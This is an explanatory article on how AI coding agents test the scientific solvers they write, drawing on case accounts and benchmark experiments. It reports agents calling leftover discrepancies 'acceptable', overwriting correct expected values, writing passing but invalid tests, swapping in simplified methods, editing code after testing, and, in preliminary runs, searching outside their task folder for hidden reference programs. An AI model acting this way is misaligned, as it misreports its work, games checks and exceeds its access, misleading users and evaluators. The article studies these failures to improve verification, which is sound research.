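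Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations before he did. He took agreement among the three as a good sign, but he still found a few cases where all three had missed terms. For example, none of them could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities. Models from different companies can share knowledge gaps. Roy similarly warned that new codes can inherit an error from the older algorithms they build on. Standard cross-checks in the field exposed other bugs. Claude did not know which checks to run, but a check took about five minutes once Schwartz named it.

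He nevertheless estimates that AI made his research ten times faster. He thinks the project would have taken him three to five months without it.

### An established code as the source of reference answers

When a trusted program already solves the same problem, its output can serve as the reference answer. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, describes using this approach in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (2026). He asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a solver that follows light and matter through the early universe and predicts the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. Cosmologists already have two standard codes for this, CLASS and CAMB. The new solver had to match the features of CLASS and also be differentiable, or able to calculate how its results respond to small changes in the inputs. Cosmology is not Mishra-Sharma's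 field, and he writes that he could not have completed the solver himself in any reasonable time.

He set a target of 0.1 per cent agreement with CLASS because CLASS and CAMB typically agree to about that level. This is a sensible way to choose a tolerance because it does not depend on the new solver's output. With a much tighter tolerance, a tester could not easily tell whether a remaining difference came from an error in the new solver or in CLASS.

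The agent wrote tests that checked its solver against reference answers from CLASS. This protects against errors shared by the solver and the tests, because an agent that misunderstands an equation cannot change what CLASS computes. The agent still decides which cases to run, which outputs to compare and how much discrepancy to accept, so it can omit a case or loosen a test.

For a while, the agent in this project tested the solver at only one set of cosmological parameters, which can hide mistakes. Suppose the rod program that omits k′ u_x has to handle a conductivity of k = 1 + ax for any value of a. At a = 0 the missing term is zero, so the program agrees with a correct one. A tester who runs only that case won't find the mistake, however many meshes and output times they add.

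Agreement with an established code also does not show which method the solver uses, because backward Euler can come within the tolerance if its steps are small enough. Agreement may be all that many users of a cosmological code need, but a user who asked for a particular method has to check for it separately.

Mishra-Sharma had the agent keep a log of its progress, and he recommends that such a log include failed approaches and why they failed. His sample entry records that the agent switched from the Tsit5 method to Kvaerno5 because the equations were too stiff for Tsit5. Stiff equations have some components that change much faster than others, which forces certain methods to take very small steps. Both methods are fifth order, so an order test might not reveal the switch, but anyone who reads the log can see it if the agent recorded it.

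After a few days the solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1 per cent across its outputs, short of the 0.1 per cent target. Mishra-Sharma says the agreement was not acceptable in every regime, so the solver was not ready for production use. The agent reconstructed the history of its own accuracy for the plot he published. He watched it spend hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once, but he concludes that agents can do in days work that would take a researcher months or even years.

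He also describes a simple loop that keeps an agent from stopping early. Whenever the agent claims to have finished, the loop sends it back to work with an instruction to continue until it reaches 0.1 per cent accuracy across the entire parameter range. In his example, the loop ends after 20 rounds or when the agent declares that it is done. A script that ran the comparison with CLASS over the whole range would be a safer way to end the loop, because the agent's declaration can rest on the same incomplete tests.

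### Discrepancies, faulty tests and simplified methods

In July 2026, OpenAI published *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues on eight research-software projects, most of them in biology. The report collects accounts from the people who ran the projects. The agents were OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the projects built a differential equation solver, but many replaced an existing scientific program, so the original could provide the reference answers.

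Philip Ewels had an agent combine 15 tools for checking the quality of RNA sequencing data into a single program called RustQC. He ran a standard analysis once with the original tools and once with RustQC, and an automatic comparison flagged any difference in values, columns or file names. The agent usually recognized the small numerical and formatting differences that remained, but it tended to call them "acceptable" or "scientifically valid" and treat the task as finished without removing them.

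Because Ewels had built the comparison himself, the agent's opinion did not affect the result. If the agent had controlled the test suite, it could have acted on that opinion by widening the tolerance. The initial work took days, and removing the differences took another month. On a large dataset, the finished program ran in 15 minutes, compared with more than 15 hours for the original tools, and produced numerically equivalent output.

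In HelixForge, by contrast, a test failed even though the code was right. HelixForge inserts known mutations into real DNA sequencing data so that researchers can check whether other software finds them. Sequencing reads come from both strands of the DNA, and one test checked the balance between the two. The test used only a sample of the reads, and the sampling made it report an imbalance that was not a fault in the program. The agents changed the program in response.

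Forbidding agents to edit tests would not have helped in this case, and it might have made matters worse because they could then have changed only the program. Someone has to establish whether the test or the program is wrong before anyone edits either. For a solver, that could mean running the suspect test on a small problem with a known solution, or on another program known to be correct.

James Ferguson's account is the one most closely related to method substitution. He used Claude Code to write svb, a library that compresses lists of integers. The agent repeatedly tried to implement simplified methods that were incorrect, and it wrote tests that passed and looked plausible but were not valid. Ferguson caught these attempts by reading the code at every iteration, not through the tests. He does not give a count of how often either problem occurred.

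A test that compresses numbers with a new library and decompresses them with the same library will pass for any two routines that undo each other, even if no other program can read the files. Ferguson's automated tests of the svb compression library instead passed data between svb and an established library, so the numbers would come back wrong if the two disagreed about the format.

Even a comparison with an established program can miss a serious error if the test problem is too uniform. Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho used GPT-5.2 to rewrite the statistics package bayesm and add new samplers. A sampler explores the plausible values of a model's parameters in a series of steps, and it should take longer steps for parameters that range more widely. The agent's code used one divided by the variance instead of the variance, so it took the shortest steps for the parameters that ranged most widely.

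On one type of model, the new samplers still agreed with the standard one within the chosen tolerance. All the parameters in that model had roughly the same range, so the mistake changed every step by a similar factor, and the automatic step-size adjustment compensated for it. In another model, one parameter ranged about nine times as widely as the others, and the sampler barely moved along it and failed standard convergence diagnostics. The mistake was undetectable on the first model, just as the time error of backward Euler is undetectable with a manufactured solution that is linear in time.

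The comparison of averages also missed a second defect in one of the samplers. Bai and Ho found it with simulation-based calibration, in which the tester chooses the answer first, as with a manufactured solution. They drew parameter values at random, generated artificial data from them, ran the sampler on the data and recorded where the true values ranked among its results. Over many repetitions, a correct sampler gives every rank equally often, but this one produced some ranks more often than others.

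An agent's own tests can be good enough when the pass condition leaves nothing to interpret. In the HI.SIM project, an agent sped up a program that simulates DNA sequencing and built its own benchmarks and regression checks with almost no human involvement. The faster version's output had to match the original program's byte for byte. Total running time on four benchmark workloads fell by 31 per cent with identical output. A substituted numerical method would rarely pass such a test, because two methods almost never give exactly the same digits. But this test only suits projects that must preserve an existing program's behaviour, so it can't be used when a user asks for Crank–Nicolson for the first time and there is no earlier output to match.

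### How much weight the accounts can bear

One clear report is enough to establish that these failures happen in real scientific work and to show what to look for. Ferguson's account, for example, shows that an agent can deliver a simplified method along with invalid tests that pass, and that someone reading the code can find the problem.

These reports cannot establish how often this happens. Li and colleagues state that their projects followed no common protocol and are not a representative sample, and that they did not independently reproduce every result. Rackauckas reports that one translation out of five was usable, but only for a single task in the summer of 2025. The amount of checking also varied. Schwartz verified every step, whereas Ewels compared outputs and did not review the code line by line. A higher number of reported errors may therefore reflect closer checking, and the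 reports leave out any errors that nobody found.

The models have changed too. Sergey Feldman, a contributor to the OpenAI report, abandoned an attempt to move an immunology program to a new software library in early 2025. His colleagues completed the move with newer agents a year later, and he now thinks it was practically impossible before Claude Opus 4.5. Even an accurate failure rate from his attempt would have poorly predicted how the newer agents performed.

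Anthropic published the accounts by Schwartz and Mishra-Sharma, which concern its own models. OpenAI published the report on the eight projects, and its employees coordinated the study and wrote the first draft of the main text. Both companies benefit from stories of difficult projects that end well. They have less reason to exaggerate errors, so the descriptions of errors are probably more reliable than the general impression of success.

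Rackauckas and the scientists who wrote the other three accounts all found the agents useful, but people whose projects failed may be less likely to write a long report. A comment under distler's blog post *Code* (2026) describes one physicist's attempts to have Claude evaluate a set of Feynman diagrams, a standard kind of calculation in particle physics. The commenter calls the results "nothing short of hopeless" and points out that software for the job has existed for decades.

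To estimate how often agents' own tests pass wrong programs, researchers need to give agents a fixed set of tasks and independently test every program the agents submit, including those that look fine.

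## A controlled experiment: 249 wrong finite element programs that passed their authors' checks

Hamdi and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on finite element programs. The finite element method divides a body into small pieces called elements, approximates the unknown quantity in each with a simple formula, and joins the pieces into one large system of equations. Agents made 1,020 attempts at 17 tasks and submitted 926 programs, 249 of which disagreed with a reference program that the agents could not see.

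All of these agents checked their programs in some way, but not all 249 submitted programs passed those checks. In 15 cases, the agent changed the program after testing it and submitted the new version unchecked. In 30 cases, the agent found a discrepancy and changed the test, or its reading of the result, instead of correcting the program.

### The tasks and the hidden reference programs

The 17 tasks cover 11 problems, because four of them appear in two or three versions with different amounts of ready-made code. They range from drawing a mesh on a disc to computing the vibration of a three-dimensional solid. Each task requires one Python function and describes in detail what it must compute, including the equations, the layout of the data and often the numerical method. The vibration task, for example, specifies the Newmark method (a family of time-stepping schemes) and a particular way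 of simplifying the masses.

After the agent submits its function, an evaluator runs it and the reference function on the same prepared inputs and compares the outputs. If any output differs by more than the tolerance, the whole submission counts as wrong.

This comparison can catch a substituted method more easily than a comparison with an exact solution, because the reference program has its own discretisation error. On the decay equation u′ = −u with 10 steps, Crank–Nicolson gives 0.36757 at t = 1 and backward Euler gives 0.38554. If the reference program uses Crank–Nicolson, a correct submission should reproduce 0.36757 almost to the last digit, so the tolerance can be very tight. Backward Euler and BDF2 would both fail, even though BDF2 has the same order as Crank–Nicolson. In the vibration task the step size is an input, so an agent can't choose smaller steps to bring another method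 within the tolerance.

A program that used a different method from the one requested would therefore usually have counted as wrong in this experiment. But Hamdi and colleagues classified what went wrong with the agents' checks and did not count the kinds of mistake in the programs, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 249 used a different method.

Six models worked as agents, each with two sets of tools and five attempts per task. Hamdi and colleagues built the first set, SimpleAgent, for the study. It lets the model run Python code and submit its answer, and its prompt includes instructions to write tests, run them and revise the program if they fail. It accepts a submission only if the most recent run ended without an error. The second, OpenHands, is an open-source framework that also gives the model a command line, files that persist between runs and a web browser. Each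 attempt was limited to two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and two hours.

In preliminary runs, some agents searched for the reference programs outside their task folder. Hamdi and colleagues then isolated OpenHands from those files but left it connected to the internet, and some agents downloaded material from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark. That repository held older tasks, so the downloads would not have directly revealed the answers to the new tasks.

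### How many of the submitted programs were wrong

The published counts give these totals:

| | SimpleAgent | OpenHands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 510 | 510 | 1,020 |
| No program to evaluate | 9 | 85 | 94 |
| Correct | 355 | 322 | 677 |
| Wrong | 146 | 103 | 249 |
| Wrong, as a share of submissions | 29.1% | 24.2% | 26.9% |

The last row matters most to a user, who can tell when an agent submits nothing but not when a submitted program is wrong. Of the 94 attempts without a submission, 91 ran out of tokens. OpenHands solved fewer tasks than SimpleAgent, but a smaller share of its submissions were wrong, possibly because many of its attempts at difficult tasks ran out of tokens before it could submit a wrong program.

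The share also varies widely between models. It was about 12 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 per cent for Kimi K3, 29 per cent for GLM-5.2, 39 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. These six do not include Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, which wrote the most correct programs when each model had to answer in a single response. Fable and Astra worked with tools only in a separate trial that paired a coder with a tester. A single agent using one of these three models might well have submitted fewer wrong programs.

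The choice of tasks matters at least as much. On three tasks, all 180 agent attempts were correct, but on two others only 6 of 120 were. Those two tasks both require the shape functions of the Specht triangle, an element for thin plates. Shape functions are formulas that describe how the solution varies inside an element. In another version of the plate task, the agents received the shape functions but no other ready-made code, and 43 of 60 attempts succeeded, compared with 4 of 60 without the shape functions. Most of the agents could write the rest of the plate program, but they rarely found a formula they did not know by running and testing their code.

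The failure rate would have been much higher than 26.9 per cent if the benchmark had included more tasks like these two, and lower without them. It also depends on the prepared inputs, because some of the 677 programs counted as correct may be wrong on inputs the evaluator did not try.

### What agents gained by running and testing their code

The same six models also attempted every task in a single response, without being able to run anything, and got 59.0 per cent right. They got 69.6 per cent right with SimpleAgent and 63.1 per cent with OpenHands.

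DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most. Its success rate rose from 32.9 to 65.9 per cent with SimpleAgent, but only to 44.7 per cent with OpenHands. With SimpleAgent it solved five tasks that it had never solved in a single response, and it did better on eight others and worse on none. On the vibration of an elastic bar, its correct programs rose from none in five attempts to all five.

Other combinations got worse. Of the 102 pairs of a model and a task for each set of tools, SimpleAgent did better than the single response in 41 and worse in 12, while OpenHands did better in 31 and worse in 18. With only five attempts per pair, chance alone would produce some changes in both directions. Running out of tokens explains others. Kimi K3 solved one version of a fracture task five times out of five in a single response but never with OpenHands, where every attempt used up the token budget. But GPT-5.6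 Luna fell from five correct programs to none on a version of the three-dimensional vibration task, even though it finished and submitted every time.

An agent that can write a correct program for a task may not do so every time. Hamdi and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds and the chance that all three do. If three of five attempts at a task are correct, any group of three must contain a correct one, so the first estimate is 100 per cent. Only one of the ten possible groups of three contains all three correct programs, so the second is 10 per cent. For Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent, the averages over all tasks were 96.5 and 77.1 per cent. A user who asks for three programs will therefore probably receive at least one that is correct, but if all three pass their own tests, the user still has to find out which are correct.

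These gains cannot be attributed to self-written tests alone. An agent that runs its code sees crashes and arrays of the wrong shape even if it never writes a test, and the experiment had no condition in which agents could run code but not test it.

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two for ordinary software by changing the prompt. They used 500 real problem reports from Python projects and judged each repair with the projects' own tests. When asked to write new test files, GPT-5.2 solved 359 problems, the same number as before, because it solved 27 new ones but failed 27 it had previously solved. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer problems and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer.

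None of these differences was statistically significant. That does not prove that the tests were useless, because the plausible effects for Kimi K2 Thinking range from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run the tests that the projects' developers had written, whereas someone who asks for a new solver usually has no such tests.

In the same runs, the presence of tests was a poor indicator of whether the program was right. Under the original prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 84.9 per cent of the problems it solved and 79.7 per cent of those it did not. GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4 per cent of all problems and solved 71.8 per cent, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 per cent and solved 63.4 per cent. Many of these files barely tested anything automatically. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 5 checks with a pass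 condition and 20 statements that printed a value for it to inspect. An agent that prints values decides afterwards whether they look right, much as Ewels's agent decided that its remaining discrepancies were "acceptable".

### What was wrong with the agents' checks

Hamdi and colleagues sorted the failures in the 249 runs into six categories. A run can belong to several, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

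| What went wrong | Runs | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases or outputs | 182 | 73.1% |
| The agent relied on general properties of the solution | 175 | 70.3% |
| Program and expected result shared an error or unchecked assumption | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent adapted the test, or its reading of the result, to a discrepancy | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the program after testing it | 15 | 6.0% |
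| The pass condition was too weak to detect a serious error | 11 | 4.4% |

The two largest categories occur together in 137 of the 249 runs. By subtraction, 220 runs, or 88 per cent, belong to at least one of them.

Tests can miss a wrong physical rule if they omit the cases that would reveal it. Two of the tasks concern a metal bar that hardens when it stretches beyond its elastic limit. Suppose the bar first yields, or starts to deform permanently, at a stress of 100, and stretching continues until the stress reaches 120. Under isotropic hardening, the elastic range grows equally in both directions, so the bar yields at −120 when the load reverses. Under kinematic hardening, the range keeps its width of 200 and shifts, so the bar yields at −80. If both rules have the same hardening rate, they give identical stresses while the bar is only being stretched. A program that uses the wrong rule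 will therefore pass any number of stretching tests, but one test with a reversed load would expose the error.

GPT-5.6 Sol's vibration program is a real example of this. The model tested it only on a cube aligned with the axes. Such a cube has right angles everywhere, so an error in how a program handles slanted elements may not affect the results.

In the second category, the agent may test plenty of cases, but its criterion is too general. For example, one task in *FEM-Bench*, an earlier benchmark by Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2025), is to compute the stiffness matrix of a beam, a table of numbers that relates forces on the beam to its movements. The beam's resistance to bending depends on I_z in one direction and on I_y in the other. One of the benchmark's deliberately faulty programs swaps the two. It still passes two general checks, because the matrix remains symmetric and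 moving the whole beam without bending it produces no force.

Comparing the beam's computed movement with a known formula reveals the swap. If one end is fixed and a force F pushes on the other, the free end moves by FL³/(3EI), where L is the length, E measures the stiffness of the material and I is either I_y or I_z, depending on the direction of the force. The benchmark's own test uses 0.04 for I_y and 0.06 for I_z, so the faulty program returns two thirds of the correct movement in one direction and one and a half times the correct movement in the other. The test would miss the mistake on a square beam, where I_y and I_z are equal, so its inputs need to be chosen to expose the suspected error.

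Too large a tolerance can make a test worthless. With the benchmark's numbers, the free end of the same beam should move by about 0.03 millimetres. A test that accepts any answer within 0.1 millimetres of that will pass a program that always returns zero, or one that moves the beam the right distance in the wrong direction. GPT-5.6 Luna's oversized tolerance on the three-dimensional vibration task was a mistake of this kind, and its submitted program failed all six of the evaluator's checks.

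A tolerance of 0.1 may look strict to someone who does not know the size of the answer. Setting the tolerance as a percentage of the expected value avoids this problem, unless the expected value is zero. A tester can also plant a simple error by running the suite on a program that returns only zeros. If that program passes, the suite needs fixing before anyone uses it to judge a real solver.

In the third category, the expected result is wrong or rests on an assumption the agent never checked. The published example is Kimi K3's misread material parameter, and such errors contributed to 16 of that model's 37 wrong programs. Only 29 of the 249 runs fall outside the two largest categories, so at least 42 of the 71 runs with a shared error or assumption also had missing cases or relied on general properties. Better coverage alone would not necessarily have corrected the faulty expected values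 in those runs.

*VerifierBench* (2026) describes how an agent can choose test cases that never check an assumption they share with the program. The agents in that study wrote programs to judge other programs' solutions. Sixteen of these judging programs contained a condition that the task did not justify, and for eight of them the agent had tested only solutions that already met the condition. In a similar case, a judging program by the model Qwen3.7 Plus treated a missing optional input as empty, although the documentation gave a default value. Every test with a valid solution supplied that input, so more tests of the same sort would also have passed.

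When an agent changes a test to match its program's output, it may already have the right answer, which differs from making the same error in both the test and the program. On the kinematic hardening task, Kimi K3 overwrote the correct expected stress, and its program later failed three of the evaluator's five checks. In the bar example, this would mean changing a test that expects yielding at −80 because the program gives −120.

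The final test suite does not show that a better test ever existed. A reader who finds the original value in the edit history still needs a reason to prefer it to the new one. In HelixForge, by contrast, the test was wrong and the agents changed a correct program. In both projects the agent knew that the program and the test disagreed, but changed the one that was correct. A hand calculation from the task description would have shown which was wrong.

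A test suite can't catch errors that an agent introduces after the last test. On the kinematic hardening task, GPT-5.6 Luna's program passed its tests, and Luna then altered the line that updates the permanent strain. The evaluator found a negative total for accumulated permanent strain, a quantity that can only grow. Luna accounts for 10 of the 15 runs in this category.

Fourteen of the 15 occurred with SimpleAgent, which checks that the latest run ended without an error but not that the submitted program is the one that ran. The system can fix this by taking the submission directly from the file that the tests just used.

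### How far the categories can be trusted

Hamdi and colleagues read more than 20 failed runs and used trial judgements by language models to help define the categories. Three models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, then separately assigned categories to all 249 runs. They chose exactly the same set for 104 runs, and GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145.

Disagreement in 58 per cent of the runs sounds worse than it is, because one difference in any category was enough to send a run to Astra. Hamdi and colleagues also measured agreement on each category with Fleiss' kappa, which is

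κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of judges, and P_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often judges assign the category. Judges assigned "missing cases" 68.1 per cent of the time, so P_e is 0.681² + 0.319², or about 0.57. The reported κ of 0.612 therefore means that pairs of judges agreed about 83 per cent of the time. κ was higher for shared errors (0.731), highest for late changes (0.880) and lowest for weak pass conditions (0.551). Judges can easily see a late change in the record, but they need to know the physical scale of an answer to say that a tolerance is too wide.

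Astra could also add categories that all three judges had left out. The final share is higher than the three judges' average in every category. For shared errors, it is 28.5 per cent, compared with an average of 23.4. The percentages therefore depend somewhat on the last judge, although the order of the categories does not change. The models may also agree because they made the same mistake, as Schwartz found when three models missed the same terms in a calculation.

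The judges saw the reference program and the evaluator's results, so unlike the agents, they knew that each program was wrong and on which inputs. This made it easy to find a test that the agent should have written, and missing cases are the most obvious explanation when a wrong program passes every test. The 73.1 per cent therefore describes how errors went undetected, and a judge who did not know the outcome might have found some of the same test suites adequate.

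*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) avoids this hindsight by instructing its judges not to use the final score or guess whether the answer is right. The official grader measures correctness separately.

The most important gap is that nobody judged the checks for the 677 correct programs, so the published data don't show whether relying on general properties is a warning sign. If the agents relied on them just as often for correct programs, in 70.3 per cent of runs, 476 correct programs and 175 wrong ones would have such checks. The wrong ones would be 26.9 per cent of these 651 programs, the same as for submissions overall, so relying on general properties would not be a warning sign. If only 30 per cent of the correct programs had such checks, 46 per cent of the programs with them would be wrong, and a reviewer would have good reason to be suspicious.

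This objection is weaker for shared errors and adapted tests. A correct program can't share an error with its tests, although it can share an unchecked assumption that happens to be true. An agent that changes a correct expected value to match a wrong program has made a mistake, even if many other agents had good reasons to change incorrect expected values.

*FeatureArc* (2026) studies agents that add features to ordinary software in stages, building on their own earlier code. It comes closer to the missing rate because it includes every stage in which the agent's own final test passed, whether or not the code was correct. Of these stages, 52.7 per cent also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. The figure was 24.5 per cent when the previous stage had failed the hidden tests, because the agents rarely noticed their earlier errors and kept building on them. Among stages whose tests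 addressed every stated requirement, 45 per cent still failed. A solver written in one session may do better, since it does not carry over earlier failures in the same way.

### Writing tests as a separate task

Hamdi and colleagues also had 15 models write tests without writing the program. Each model received a description of the function and, for each test, a name and a sentence about what it should check. It did not have access to the reference program or the faulty programs the researchers had prepared. Under the scoring rule, which comes from FEM-Bench, a test counts only if it accepts the reference program and rejects every faulty program assigned to it.

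A test must both accept the reference program and reject the faulty ones, because a test that accepted every program, or rejected every program, would still meet one of these conditions. The faults in the 2025 benchmark include swapped quantities, wrong signs, missing physical terms and a function that returns random numbers.

The best programmers were often not the best testers:

| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
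|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

Fable ranked first of 15 at programming and eighth at testing, while Luna ranked eleventh at programming and third at testing. The two scores use different measures, so Fable's 87.1 per cent for programming and 49.9 per cent for testing do not show that it is worse at testing. The combined testing score also does not distinguish tests that let errors through from tests that rejected the correct program. Some of Fable's failed tests may have been of the second kind, which in practice could lead an agent to damage working code.

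It also depends heavily on which tests the benchmark requires. Fable scored zero on one version of the three-dimensional vibration task and 100 per cent on another, although both versions require the same function.

The gap between writing correct programs and writing successful tests is clearest on individual tasks. In the easiest version of the plate task, the model receives all the component functions and has to combine them. The 15 models wrote 73 correct programs in 75 attempts, but only about 13 per cent of their tests succeeded, and nine models wrote no successful tests. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues had seen the same pattern with older models on a buckling problem, where nine of ten models wrote a correct program from supplied components and none wrote a successful test.

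With the Specht shape functions, by contrast, about 85 per cent of the tests succeeded, but only 4 of 75 programs were correct. Even when agents could run code and revise it, they got the functions right in just 2 of 60 attempts. An agent can learn from a test that its formula is wrong without learning the right one. The tests may also reject the benchmark's faulty programs but accept the different mistakes that agents make.

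A good score on the test-writing task does not guarantee good self-testing. Luna ranked third among the testers, yet it submitted more wrong programs than any of the other five agents, and the judges found missing cases in 59 of its 68 failures. The test-writing task specified what each test should examine, but as an agent Luna had to decide that for itself, and it was testing a program it had just written.

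## Experiments that move the check away from the solver's author

A single agent normally decides what to test, works out the expected results and declares the program finished. Several research groups have built systems that give some of these jobs to someone or something else. The errors such a system can miss depend largely on the source of its reference answer, which may be the generated solver itself, a person, a set of automatic rules or a second model.

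### A solver that reports its own residual

*AutoNumerics* (Du, Sun and Yang, 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language problem into a solver, using the language model GPT-4.1 in every role. The model writes out the equation with its boundary and initial conditions, then proposes ten numerical schemes and ranks them. The system writes programs for the five ranked highest and debugs each on a coarse grid before running it on a fine one.

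If the problem has a known exact solution, the system compares the output with it. If not, it usually relies on the residual, which is what remains when the computed solution goes back into the equation. Write the equation as L(u) = f, where L(u) contains the terms with u and f is the source. For the heat equation, L(u) = u_t − u_xx and f = s. The relative residual is

‖L(u) − f‖ / (‖f‖ + 10⁻¹²)

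where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the integrated square. The generated solver has to compute this number and return it, and the system then checks that the value is valid. The solver's author therefore also writes the check.

What a small residual proves depends on how the program calculates the derivatives. On the decay equation u′ = −u, each backward Euler step solves

[u(t + h) − u(t)] / h + u(t + h) = 0

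A program that uses the left-hand side as its residual will get zero, apart from rounding, at any step size, because this residual only checks that the program solved its own difference equation. With 10 steps, the program's error at t = 1 is still 0.01766.

The same calculation becomes a sharp test of the method if the tester takes the difference formula from the request. Crank–Nicolson requires

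[u(t + h) − u(t)] / h + ½ [u(t) + u(t + h)] = 0

With backward Euler's values, the left-hand side equals (h/2) u(t + h), which is 5 per cent of the solution when h = 0.1. With BDF2's values, it is about 0.3 per cent, even though BDF2 has the same order as Crank–Nicolson. With values from a correct Crank–Nicolson program, it is zero apart from rounding error. The test requires the solver's output at every time step, but not an exact solution or a second run.

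A residual also stays small if the solver and the residual use the same wrong equation. For example, the rod program that omits k′ u_x gives a temperature at x = 0.2 that is 11 per cent wrong, but its residual is close to zero when computed from its own equation. When computed from the requested equation, the relative residual is about 0.20. In Du and colleagues' system, a model writes out the equation, and the solver and the residual both depend on that version. If the model dropped the term at this stage, the residual would not reveal the error.

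The formula checks the equation but not the boundary or initial conditions. With no source, a temperature of zero everywhere satisfies the heat equation exactly, even if the initial temperature should be sin(πx). The formula is also hard to use when there is no source, because it then divides by 10⁻¹², so an acceptable residual of 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁶. Dividing by the size of the separate terms, ‖u_t‖ + ‖u_xx‖, would avoid this.

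A numerical solution can have a small residual in the right equation and still have a large error. For −u″ − cu = f on a rod with u = 0 at both ends and c = π² − 0.01, a residual of 0.001 sin(πx) corresponds to an error of 0.1 sin(πx), which is a hundred times as large. With c = 0, the same residual corresponds to an error of about 0.0001 sin(πx). A tester needs to know how strongly the equation amplifies a residual before choosing a tolerance.

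Du and colleagues report results for 24 problems, 19 of which have explicit exact solutions. On 11 of the 19, the relative error was at most 10⁻⁶. The worst failures were a fourth-order equation, with an error of 61 per cent, and a five-dimensional one, with an error of 98 per cent. They measured these errors directly against the exact solutions, which came from outside the generated programs. The system chooses its own method, so the results do not show how it would handle a request for a particular one.

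### Checks that people prepare

A person can supply the relation that the output must satisfy. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair faulty programs from SciCode, a benchmark of research programming problems. In the main comparison, every agent received written rules based on the public problem statement. Each rule specified a function, a test input, the relation to check and a tolerance. Half of the agents could also call a ready-made program that applied the rules to their current code. The researchers wrote or reviewed these checks, and a separate evaluator graded the finished programs.

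One check tests whether a program used Numerov's method, as requested. The method solves equations of the form u″ = fu and requires a particular combination of three neighbouring values to be zero. The check puts the program's output into this relation on three grids and accepts a relative residual of up to 10⁻⁸. For u″ = −u with a spacing of 0.1, ordinary central differences would leave a residual of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and fail. Exact values would leave about 10⁻⁹, so a program that used another very accurate method could also pass.

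A person's choice of relation also matters when checking a function that describes how a field changes under rotation. Ning and colleagues deliberately transposed the rotation, so it turned the field the wrong way. The faulty version still preserved lengths, had the correct inverse and left the field unchanged at zero angle. Only comparing the field's values before and after a known rotation exposed the mistake.

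The agents used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and had the same budgets. These are the numbers of complete repairs in the matched comparisons:

| Tasks | Written rules | Rules and callable checks |
|---|---|---|
| First group of new SciCode tasks (8) | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Second group of new SciCode tasks (7) | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Larger SciCode group (12) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| SciCode tasks used while developing the checks (5) | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
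| Partial differential equations (12) | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

Across the two groups of new SciCode tasks, the totals are 29 of 30 with callable checks and 26 of 30 with written rules. Three of the 15 tasks favoured the callable checks, one favoured the written rules and 11 tied. If the checks made no difference, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur by chance 62.5 per cent of the time. In the first group, the callable checks had an advantage of 12.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval −12.5 to 43.75), which disappears when one molecular simulation task is excluded. The gain from 3 to 7 repairs is larger, but the researchers had developed checks for those same five problems, so it is weaker evidence about new problems.

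The checks also missed most of the original errors. All 15 starting programs in the two new groups were wrong, but only three violated a check. A user who relied on the checks would have accepted the other 12. On the molecular task, the starting program passed all five checks. Both agents with callable checks still repaired it, using their own Python code to find faults in the pressure and in the treatment of particles that cross the edge of the simulated box. The checks did not identify these faults, though they may have helped the agents indirectly.

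This experiment measures what agents gain from ready-made code for checks they could have written themselves. Both groups had the researchers' rules, so it does not measure the value of getting the reference from someone else. A comparison with agents that had to invent their own rules would be closer to the problem of self-written tests.

On the two new groups of SciCode tasks, the agents with ready-made, callable checks used almost twice as much processor time to run code. But on the partial differential equations, they produced 31 per cent less model output than the agents with written rules. Ning and colleagues did not record how long the researchers took to write the checks, so we can't tell whether preparing them for a single solver would save time overall.

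### Automatic checks around a model-written specification

General mathematical rules need less preparation because the same ones apply to many problems. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, tests a system with three agents. A Plan Agent turns the user's request into a structured specification, an Execute Agent writes and runs the solver, and a Judge Agent checks their work.

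The Judge makes five checks before the solver runs: for inconsistent units; for incompatible boundary and initial conditions; for equations without a unique stable solution or time steps too large for the method; for a wrongly classified problem; and for a computation too large to run. After the run, it checks the result for violations of conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits. A failed check before the run leads to up to three redesigns or a refusal to solve the problem.

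The best evidence comes from 72 problems that 12 scientists at different institutions had already solved in their own research. A coordinator from outside the company collected all the problems before the system attempted any. The scientists supplied their own solutions for comparison, providing the independent reference answers that a self-written test lacks. The system solved 64 of the 72 problems (89 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 95) with the Judge and 38 (53 per cent) without it. On the 24 hardest problems, the Judge raised the number of successes from 7 to 19.

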